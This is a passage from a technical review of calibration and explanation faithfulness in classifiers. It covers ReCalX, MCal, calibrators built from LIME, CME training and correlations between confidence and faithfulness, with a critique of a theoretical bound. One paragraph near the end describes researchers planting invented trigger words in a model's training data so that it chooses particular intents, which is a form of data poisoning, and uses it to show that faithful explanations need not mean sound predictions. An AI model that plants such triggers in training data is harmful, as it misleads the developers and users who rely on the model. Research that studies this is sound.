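In the experiments, 200 validation examples with ten altered copies each were enough to fit a bin. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted labels stay the same.

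The next table shows the calibration error at the worst removal level for some of the models. The image classifiers come from ImageNet experiments with black patches. The last two rows show networks trained on tabular credit data, with removed values replaced by the average.

| Model | Original | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, images | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
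| DenseNet121, images | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer (ViT), images | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP, images | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| Multilayer perceptron, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

Decker and colleagues report 16 such comparisons in their main results. ReCalX lowered the worst error in all of them, by 7% to 97%. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on complete inputs, increased that error in nine. The advice to calibrate before explaining is therefore risky if developers calibrate only on complete inputs.

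ReCalX still uses one temperature for all feature sets of the same size. In the film-review example, both words would share a temperature because each is the only word kept. If the bin held equal numbers of the two kinds of text, the best temperature would be about 2.8. Confidence would fall to 84% for the name, which is nearly right, but to 60% for the opinion word, which is too low. With the baseline bias also corrected, predictive power would be 0.188 for the name and 0.079 for the opinion word. The order would now be right, but the opinion word's value would be too low.

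Explanations also became more stable. Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to ImageNet pictures and measured how much the attribution scores moved. The average movement fell by 3% to 23% across 24 combinations of model, attribution method and replacement. This is only indirect evidence of better explanations, because a method that gave every picture the same scores would be perfectly stable. Higher temperatures also tend to shrink the differences between probabilities, so the scores could move less in absolute terms without their ranking becoming more stable.

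To test whether ReCalX identifies important features, the researchers ranked features by their average Shapley values over 1,000 tabular examples, then retrained the model without the top-ranked ones. On electricity price data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and 24% with the ranking made without ReCalX. On the four datasets in the main results, removing the features ranked highest with ReCalX consistently led to a larger loss when the two rankings differed. But a retrained model can rely on different features than the original did, so this test measures how useful the features are for predicting the label, not how much the original model used them.

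An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared explanations with the image regions that people considered important. With better calibration, the rank correlation with human judgements rose from 0.164 to 0.240 for Shapley values on DenseNet. It rose for both Shapley values and LIME on all three models tested, though the gains for LIME were small. The explanations also overlapped slightly more with the labelled objects. Neither measure is suitable for finding shortcuts, because if a model recognised cows by the grass behind them, a faithful explanation would score poorly on both.

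### The bound for a single explanation

The second theorem of Decker and colleagues concerns the explanation of one prediction. It compares the actual attribution scores $\phi(x)$ with the scores $\phi^*(x)$ that a perfectly calibrated version of the model would give. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi^*(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

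where $d$ is the number of features and $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all feature sets.

For 95% certainty, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the square root in the bound is about 4.9. A Shapley value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. Even with a calibration error of zero, the bound is above this maximum. It falls below 4 only for certainty levels under about 86%, and at 50% it is still almost 2.4. The bound as printed in both the workshop paper and the preprint of the full paper therefore gives no useful guarantee for Shapley values at the usual levels of certainty.

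The first term is useful without the second. Pinsker's inequality implies that the squared gap between a reported probability and its calibrated value is, on average over inputs, at most half the calibration error. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such probabilities, so its mean squared error over many inputs is at most $2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$. The second term, the square root, is exactly the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single draw from a range of 0 to 4, which is too wide to be informative.

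For the ViT in the table above, the bound on the average would fall from 0.52 to 0.016 with ReCalX. That corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.72 per Shapley value before recalibration and 0.12 after. These figures are optimistic because the published errors pool all feature sets at each removal level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. An error of 0.12 could still change the ranking, because the Shapley value of a single image region is often smaller.

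### Explaining the model or the data

Whether the calibrated model's explanation is the ideal, as the theorem assumes, depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations of what a particular model does from explanations of how the features relate to the label.

A person who has been refused a loan needs an explanation that credits only the features the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's features in order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster with Shapley values that credit only the features the model uses than with ones that spread credit to correlated features. The model ignores some of those correlated features, so changing them did not affect the predicted risk.

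A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response needs the second kind of explanation, because the biologist uses the model only to study the data. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes were relevant, the version that spreads credit found more of those 40.

Recalibration with correct labels mixes the two aims. If a model's confidence is 99% when its input is only a director's name, that is a fact about the model, even if its accuracy on such inputs is only 80%. ReCalX replaces the 99% with a figure closer to the accuracy. The resulting explanation shows how much information the model's outputs contain about the label, which is not quite the same as how strongly the model responds to each word.

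ReCalX can even give credit to a word that the model ignores, because removing any word may change the temperature. Suppose that every review consists of an opinion word ("wonderful" or "awful") and the word "yesterday". The model ignores "yesterday". Its log-odds of "positive" are 4 for "wonderful", −4 for "awful", and 2 if the opinion word is masked. Half of the reviews are positive, and the model is right on 98.2% of complete reviews, so those need no correction. The best temperature is about 2.1 with one word masked. With both masked, it grows without limit, which brings the probability to 50%. For a review with "wonderful", the probabilities of "positive" are:

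| Words kept | Original | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| "yesterday" | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| "wonderful" | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the original model, the Shapley values are 0.10 for "wonderful" and 0 for "yesterday". With ReCalX, they are 0.32 and 0.17. The value for "wonderful" improves because the original model leaned towards "positive" on empty texts, which hid most of the word's effect. But "yesterday" now gets a third of the credit, although the model ignores it. Perfect calibration for each set of words, instead of each level of removal, would give 0.48 and 0, so the false credit comes from sharing temperatures between sets, not from calibration. In a longer text, the false credit would be split among many ignored words, so it might not change which word ranks first.

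Like ReCalX, Sridhar and colleagues' MCal corrects the outputs separately for each level of removal, but it fits the correction to the model's own predictions on the complete inputs instead of to the correct labels. If the director's name alone matches the correct label 80% of the time and the model's full-text prediction 95% of the time, ReCalX adjusts the confidence towards 80% and MCal towards 95%. The second figure is a better guide to how much the model relies on the name. MCal also adds a fitted constant for each label, so it can remove a bias towards one label, which a temperature can only weaken. Its disadvantage is that it can change the predicted label of an altered input.

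### What this means for finding shortcuts

Recalibration should make a shortcut easier to see. In the film-review example, correcting the classifier's confidence moved the director's name from last to first in the attribution ranking, although the classifier relied on the name exactly as much as before.

The choice of validation data matters more here than in ordinary calibration. If a developer fits ReCalX to reviews in which the names no longer predict the label, the model's predictions from the name alone are right only half the time. Perfect calibration would then give the name a predictive power of zero, even if the model follows it in every review. Out-of-distribution data reveal a shortcut when developers measure accuracy, but recalibrating explanations on such data could hide it. Developers should fit ReCalX to data in which the suspected shortcut still works. MCal avoids some of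 this problem because it doesn't use the correct labels.

None of these experiments used a text encoder such as BERT. Scafarto and colleagues tested only images. Decker and colleagues tested images and tables, and listed natural language as future work in their workshop paper. Sridhar and colleagues tested text by replacing words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS", but their model was Llama 3.1, a decoder. Fitting a separate correction for each level of removal reduced the model's bias more than a single correction did. But the comparison of LIME and Shapley explanations that Sridhar and colleagues published used brain scans.

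BERT may well have the same problem, since LIME's precision on planted shortcuts depended on which token replaced the removed words. Researchers could repeat those tests by running LIME on BERT's original, ReCalX and MCal outputs, and compare how often the planted tokens rank first. The two-token shortcuts would be the most informative, because LIME often missed one of the tokens. Also running LIME on the original logits would show whether recalibration does more than avoid probabilities so close to 100% that they barely change when a word is removed.

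## Do attributions show when a prediction is wrong?

A shortcut can make a model confidently wrong, so attributions might warn of an error when the model's confidence does not. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence pair "contradiction", with nearly all of the attribution on the word "no" in the hypothesis and almost none on the premise. Those scores would give a reader reason to doubt the label, even if the model's confidence was high.

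Two groups built methods on this idea in 2021 and 2022, using BERT-era models. Studies from 2026 measured both calibration and faithfulness on the same set of newer models, which makes it possible to check whether the two are correlated.

### A second model that predicts errors

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) considered a developer who wants to use a model on a new kind of text but cannot retrain it. They trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether each of the original model's answers is right. They did not measure expected calibration error (ECE).

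1. Compute a LIME score for every word of the input.
2. Tag each word with properties, such as its part of speech and whether it comes from the question or the passage. For sentence pairs, also record whether the word appears in both sentences.
3. For each property, add up the scores of the words that have it.
4. Train a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on these sums, the original model's probabilities and simple counts of the properties, using up to 500 labelled examples from the new domain.

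For the made-up question "Who painted Guernica in Paris?", LIME might give "Guernica" a score of 0.30 and "Paris" 0.12. The feature "attribution to proper nouns in the question" would then be their sum, 0.42.

Their main experiments started with a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They applied it to TriviaQA, which uses text from the web, to HotpotQA, where many questions need several steps of reasoning, and to SQuAD-Adv. In SQuAD-Adv, every passage ends with an added sentence that shares many words with the question but contains a wrong answer. A model that takes its answer from the sentence most like the question will get it wrong, so this is the closest they come to testing for a shortcut.

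To score a calibrator, they ranked the questions by its output, let the model answer only the top-ranked share, and averaged answer quality over all possible shares. The table gives this average, out of 100.

| New data | Confidence alone | Calibrator without attributions | Calibrator with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

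On SQuAD-Adv, the full method gained 13 points over confidence alone, and half of that gain came from the attributions. When the model answered only the quarter of the questions that the full method ranked highest, its F1 score was 92.3, compared with 72.4 for the quarter with the highest confidence. On the two natural datasets, the attributions added less than two points.

They also applied an MNLI model to QNLI and MRPC, which have only two labels each. The gains over confidence were much larger there (31 points or more), but the original model was right on only 50.5% of QNLI examples. With two labels, knowing that an answer is wrong identifies the right one, so the calibrator was in effect a new classifier. Attributions contributed 0.6 points of AUC on QNLI and 1.7 on MRPC.

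The method needs few labels. With 100 examples instead of 500, the scores were 78.7 on SQuAD-Adv, 77.2 on TriviaQA and 76.5 on HotpotQA, still above confidence alone. Without attributions, a calibrator trained on 100 examples did worse than confidence on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. However, a developer who can retrain the original model will usually get better results by using the labels for that. Fine-tuning it on the same 500 examples gave 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, though only 77.6 on TriviaQA. LIME is also slow here because it queries the model 2,048 times per question.

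The warning signs did not transfer to SQuAD-Adv, which is a more serious limit for finding shortcuts. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA helped on HotpotQA, and one trained on HotpotQA helped on TriviaQA. But on SQuAD-Adv they scored 69.3 and 68.8, below the 70.9 for confidence alone. A developer therefore needs labelled examples in which the shortcut fails, and can use those to measure the drop in accuracy directly.

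On SQuAD-Adv, the calibrator's most important feature was the attribution to proper nouns in the question. Ye and Durrett explain that the added sentences typically contain the wrong names, so a model that uses the names in the question is more likely to be right. The calibrator relied on a sign that the model had used relevant words in the question, and a developer could look for that sign without knowing exactly which shortcut the model uses otherwise.

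### Attributions as a training signal

*Calibration Meets Explanation* (Li, Hu and Chen, 2022) used attributions to lower a model's confidence during training. The researchers reasoned that when a model finds no strong evidence for any label, its attribution scores and confidence should both be low. Their method, CME, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a wrong prediction looks better supported than a right one.

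For each text $x$, CME takes the attention that each word gets from the marker token in the second-to-last layer and multiplies it by its gradient. It makes these scores positive and applies a softmax, so that they add up to 1. The support for a prediction is

$$t(x) = \lVert a(x)\rVert_2 \cdot c(x)$$

where $\lVert a(x)\rVert_2$ is the length of the list of scores, which is greatest when one word dominates, and $c(x)$ is the confidence. For every pair of a wrong and a right prediction in a training batch, the penalty is

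$$\max\big(0,\; t(x_{\text{wrong}}) - t(x_{\text{right}})\big)^2$$

If the wrong prediction has a length of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9, and the right one has 0.3 and 0.8, the products are 0.36 and 0.24 and the penalty is 0.0144. If the values are swapped, there is no penalty.

The table compares the ECE, in percent, of ordinary training and CME before temperature scaling. The models were trained on SNLI, Quora question pairs and SWAG, and the last three rows show results on the new data corresponding to each. The figures for ordinary training come from Desai and Durrett.

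| Test data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, CME | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Quora question pairs | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| SWAG | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| MNLI | 7.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Twitter paraphrases | 8.5 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| HellaSwag | 12.6 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 9.0 |

CME lowered the error on data like the training data by 30% to 56%, with almost no change in test accuracy. Among the new datasets, it helped greatly only on MNLI, which shares artifacts such as negation with SNLI. BERT's one-point improvement on HellaSwag is smaller than the variation between training runs.

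Li and colleagues report much lower calibration error after temperature scaling than Desai and Durrett do. For BERT on HellaSwag, for example, scaling reduced it from 11.6% to 2.1%, while Desai and Durrett were left with 12.8%. The comparison is probably uneven, because Li and colleagues seem to have fitted a separate temperature on HellaSwag's own development set, whereas Desai and Durrett fitted theirs on SWAG. With CME, BERT's error on SWAG was already only 1.2% before scaling, so the best temperature for SWAG should be close to 1 and could hardly reduce the error on HellaSwag so much.

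It is also unclear how much the attributions matter, because scores differ very little after a softmax. In a 20-word text where one word has a raw score of 1 and the rest have 0, the vector of softmax scores has a length of 0.237, only 6% more than if all the words had equal scores. Confidence varies far more than that, so it may account for most of the penalty. However, a version that used confidence alone generally had a higher ECE on the Quora pairs, the only dataset for which the paper reports this comparison.

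The experiments with CME did not test for shortcuts. CME could in principle discourage them, because it penalizes wrong predictions that have concentrated attribution scores and high confidence, and a wrong prediction based on "no" would have both. But the penalty applies only to wrong predictions during training, and in SNLI, relying on the word "no" rarely leads a model to a wrong prediction.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

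The 2026 studies judge explanations without knowing what the model really used. Two common measures for this are comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the predicted label falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those words are kept:

$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k})\big], \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\big[p(x) - p(x_{k})\big]$$

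Here $p$ is the model's probability for the label it predicted on the full text, $x_{\setminus k}$ is the text without its $k$ top-ranked words, $x_k$ is those words alone, and $K$ is a set of cutoffs, such as 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For example, a classifier might give "negative" a probability of 0.95 for a full review, 0.40 for the review without "awful" and "boring", and 0.90 for those two words alone. At that cutoff, the comprehensiveness is $0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$ and the sufficiency is $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$.

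Like the deletion area, both measures depend on the model's confidence as well as on the ranking. A less confident model has less probability to lose, so its scores tend to be lower. Any study that compares these measures with calibration has to account for this built-in connection.

### Confidence and faithfulness, one prediction at a time

Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, asked whether a model's more confident predictions also have more faithful explanations. They studied typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers and return a probability for each answer in a single pass. They tested several versions of Laya, the encoder from the attention-blocking experiments, and Jev, a commercial model whose developer, TypeSafe, has not published its design.

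The texts were requests to a voice assistant, in Portuguese and English. For each request, the model had to pick the user's intent from five options: the correct intent and four random others. Brom and Li removed each word in turn and ranked the words by how far the probability fell. They then removed words cumulatively in that order and measured the deletion area, which is smaller for a more faithful ranking. The table gives the results for Laya on 1,000 requests per language. A positive correlation in the last column means that more confident predictions had *less* faithful explanations.

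| Version of Laya | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Area, ranked order | Area, random order | Correlation of confidence with area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, Portuguese | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.25 |
| Multilingual, Portuguese | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.490 | 0.675 | −0.38 |
| Multilingual, English | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.514 | 0.693 | −0.13 |
| English version, English | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.555 | 0.723 | 0.09 |

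The rankings were better than random in every case, but the correlation with confidence was weak to moderate and changed sign. Two opposite effects, both untested, may explain this. With five options, a prediction at 40% confidence may fall only to about 20%, half its starting value, as words are removed, so its area stays large. That would make low-confidence predictions look less faithful. A prediction at 99.99% may stay high after several words are removed, which also keeps the area large. The fine-tuned version was right 97.3% of the time and probably made many of these very confident predictions, while the untuned multilingual version was right on 73.1% of the same requests and made many low-confidence ones.

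A high probability does not show whether a prediction depends on one word or several. For a question about the time difference between California and New York, the fine-tuned version gave its answer a probability of 0.997, and one word, "horária" (the "time" in "time difference"), accounted for almost all of it. For a request to be notified about events in a calendar, the probability was 0.9999, and removing any one word made no difference. Several words supported the same answer, so removing them one at a time did not show which ones mattered.

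Across the four rows, the ranked order's margin over the random order was largest where the ECE was highest and smallest where the ECE was lowest. Four rows are too few to support a general rule. The pattern also weakens after temperature scaling, when the three versions without fine-tuning have almost the same ECE but still differ in faithfulness.

A second test by Brom and Li avoids part of the problem with the deletion area. They split each request into at most eight pieces, ran the model on every combination of pieces, and ranked the pieces by their exact Shapley values. They scored each ranking by the percentage of all possible orders of the same pieces that it matched or beat at lowering the log-odds, so each request was compared only with itself. More confident predictions now had *more* faithful explanations in all four Laya cases, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.25. The effect was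 tiny, as an increase of ten in the log-odds went with a rise of 4 to 10 percentage points in a score that averaged 93% to 95%. For Jev, the direction was clear in only one of four cases.

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.96. Brom and Li did not test whether combining attributions with confidence would improve on confidence alone, although Ye and Durrett had done so.

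### Calibration and faithfulness across models

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* covers seven typed decision models that anyone can download, and uses HANS as one of its calibration tests. For six of the models, the study also measures the comprehensiveness of KernelSHAP explanations on 60 ordinary inference pairs and 40 synthetic notes about emergency patients. The last row of the table gives each column's rank correlation with comprehensiveness, calculated for this report from the published figures.

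| Model | Comprehensiveness | ECE, ordinary pairs | ECE, patient notes | ECE, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimble-9B | 0.602 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.587 | 0.029 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.541 | 0.037 | 0.166 | 0.189 |
| d1-3B | 0.521 | 0.071 | 0.134 | 0.064 |
| Laya-421M | 0.507 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.178 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.483 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.075 |
| Rank correlation | – | −0.83 | −0.26 | −0.09 |

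On ordinary pairs, better-calibrated models had more comprehensive explanations. If the six models were ordered at random, a correlation this strong in that direction would appear about 3% of the time, so it could be real. But the correlation nearly disappears on the patient notes, and half of the ECE values differ by less than their margins of error. Also, a model that is less sure of its answers will have lower comprehensiveness even if its word rankings are just as good.

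The correlation is close to zero on HANS, where the shortcut fails. Tev1-0.8B had the third-highest comprehensiveness but the highest calibration error on HANS. However, its comprehensiveness was measured on other texts, because the study left HANS out of the attribution tests for having no human-marked words. Comprehensiveness doesn't require such marks, so the study could have measured it on HANS too.

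A third of the patient notes contained an alarming but irrelevant detail, such as a relative's insistence on an ambulance. For Tev1-0.8B, only 12% to 19% of the top-ranked words in those notes came from the irrelevant detail, compared with about 25% for random words. But this covers only notes that the model classified correctly. If the share were higher in the notes it got wrong, the attributions would have worked as a warning. The model's accuracy on the full set of notes was 62%, so it made enough mistakes to check this.

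### Pruning

Brom and Li cite *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that faithfulness and calibration change independently when developers prune a model, removing parts of it to save computation. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five decoder language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On eight datasets, they measured accuracy, ECE, and the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and KernelSHAP explanations.

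Their conclusion differs from the one in the citation. They found that faithfulness and calibration can each change a lot while accuracy stays nearly the same. For example, removing eight layers from Llama-2 lowered its accuracy on yes/no questions only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.28 to 0.11. They did not test faithfulness and calibration against each other.

Tropeano and colleagues judged that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, and that it worsened calibration in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. These counts suggest that faithfulness and calibration often got worse together. One would expect this from damaging a model, and it doesn't show that either change caused the other.

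The main exception was Qwen-3, whose calibration improved on film reviews and tweets. On the tweets, removing 16 layers from its 8-billion-parameter version lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.23 to −0.01 and its sufficiency from 0.23 to −0.02. The drop in comprehensiveness suggests that the explanations got worse as calibration improved, but lower sufficiency is supposed to be better. A general loss of confidence would lower both measures, as Tropeano and colleagues point out, so the figures may reflect Qwen-3's lower confidence more than the quality of its explanations.

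### Are shortcuts the cause?

Together, the 2026 results show at most a weak link between confidence and explanation quality, and its direction depends on the model and the measure. None isolates shortcuts as the cause. That would require comparing predictions that rely on a shortcut with equally confident predictions that do not.

Ye and Durrett came closest, because SQuAD-Adv changes passages only by adding misleading sentences. Every passage in their main test contained such a sentence. In another test, on an equal mix of original and altered passages, the score was 85.0 for confidence alone, 91.5 for a calibrator without attributions and 94.5 for a calibrator with them. Attributions therefore helped identify errors that a misleading sentence had caused, but the calibrator had trained on passages with the same kind of sentence.

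Results from Brom and Li suggest that a high faithfulness score for an explanation is no sign that the prediction is sound. They planted invented words in Laya's training data that forced the model to choose particular intents. When they ranked all 56 intents by the faithfulness of their explanations, after allowing for confidence, the three intents with planted words came 2nd, 3rd and 6th. A prediction that depends on one or two words is easy to explain faithfully, whether or not those words are good evidence. Someone still has to check which words the explanation highlights to find the shortcut.

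Word scores can also miss a shortcut that is not in the text. Given an empty request, the fine-tuned version of Laya still chose the correct intent 42% of the time, compared with 18% before fine-tuning, because it favoured intents that were common in its training data. When Brom and Li made the wrong options harder to rule out, the fine-tuned versions were more accurate than Jev only where an empty request already produced the right answer. The version that scored 42% was also the best calibrated in the table above.

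HANS would allow a more direct test. Laya and Tev1-0.8B failed on most pairs in which a word such as "if" keeps the hypothesis from following from the premise, but each got about 14 to 18 right. Researchers could compare the attribution of these words in the pairs each model got right with their attribution in the pairs it got wrong at similar confidence. If it were consistently lower in the wrong ones, attributions would help identify errors that confidence does not.
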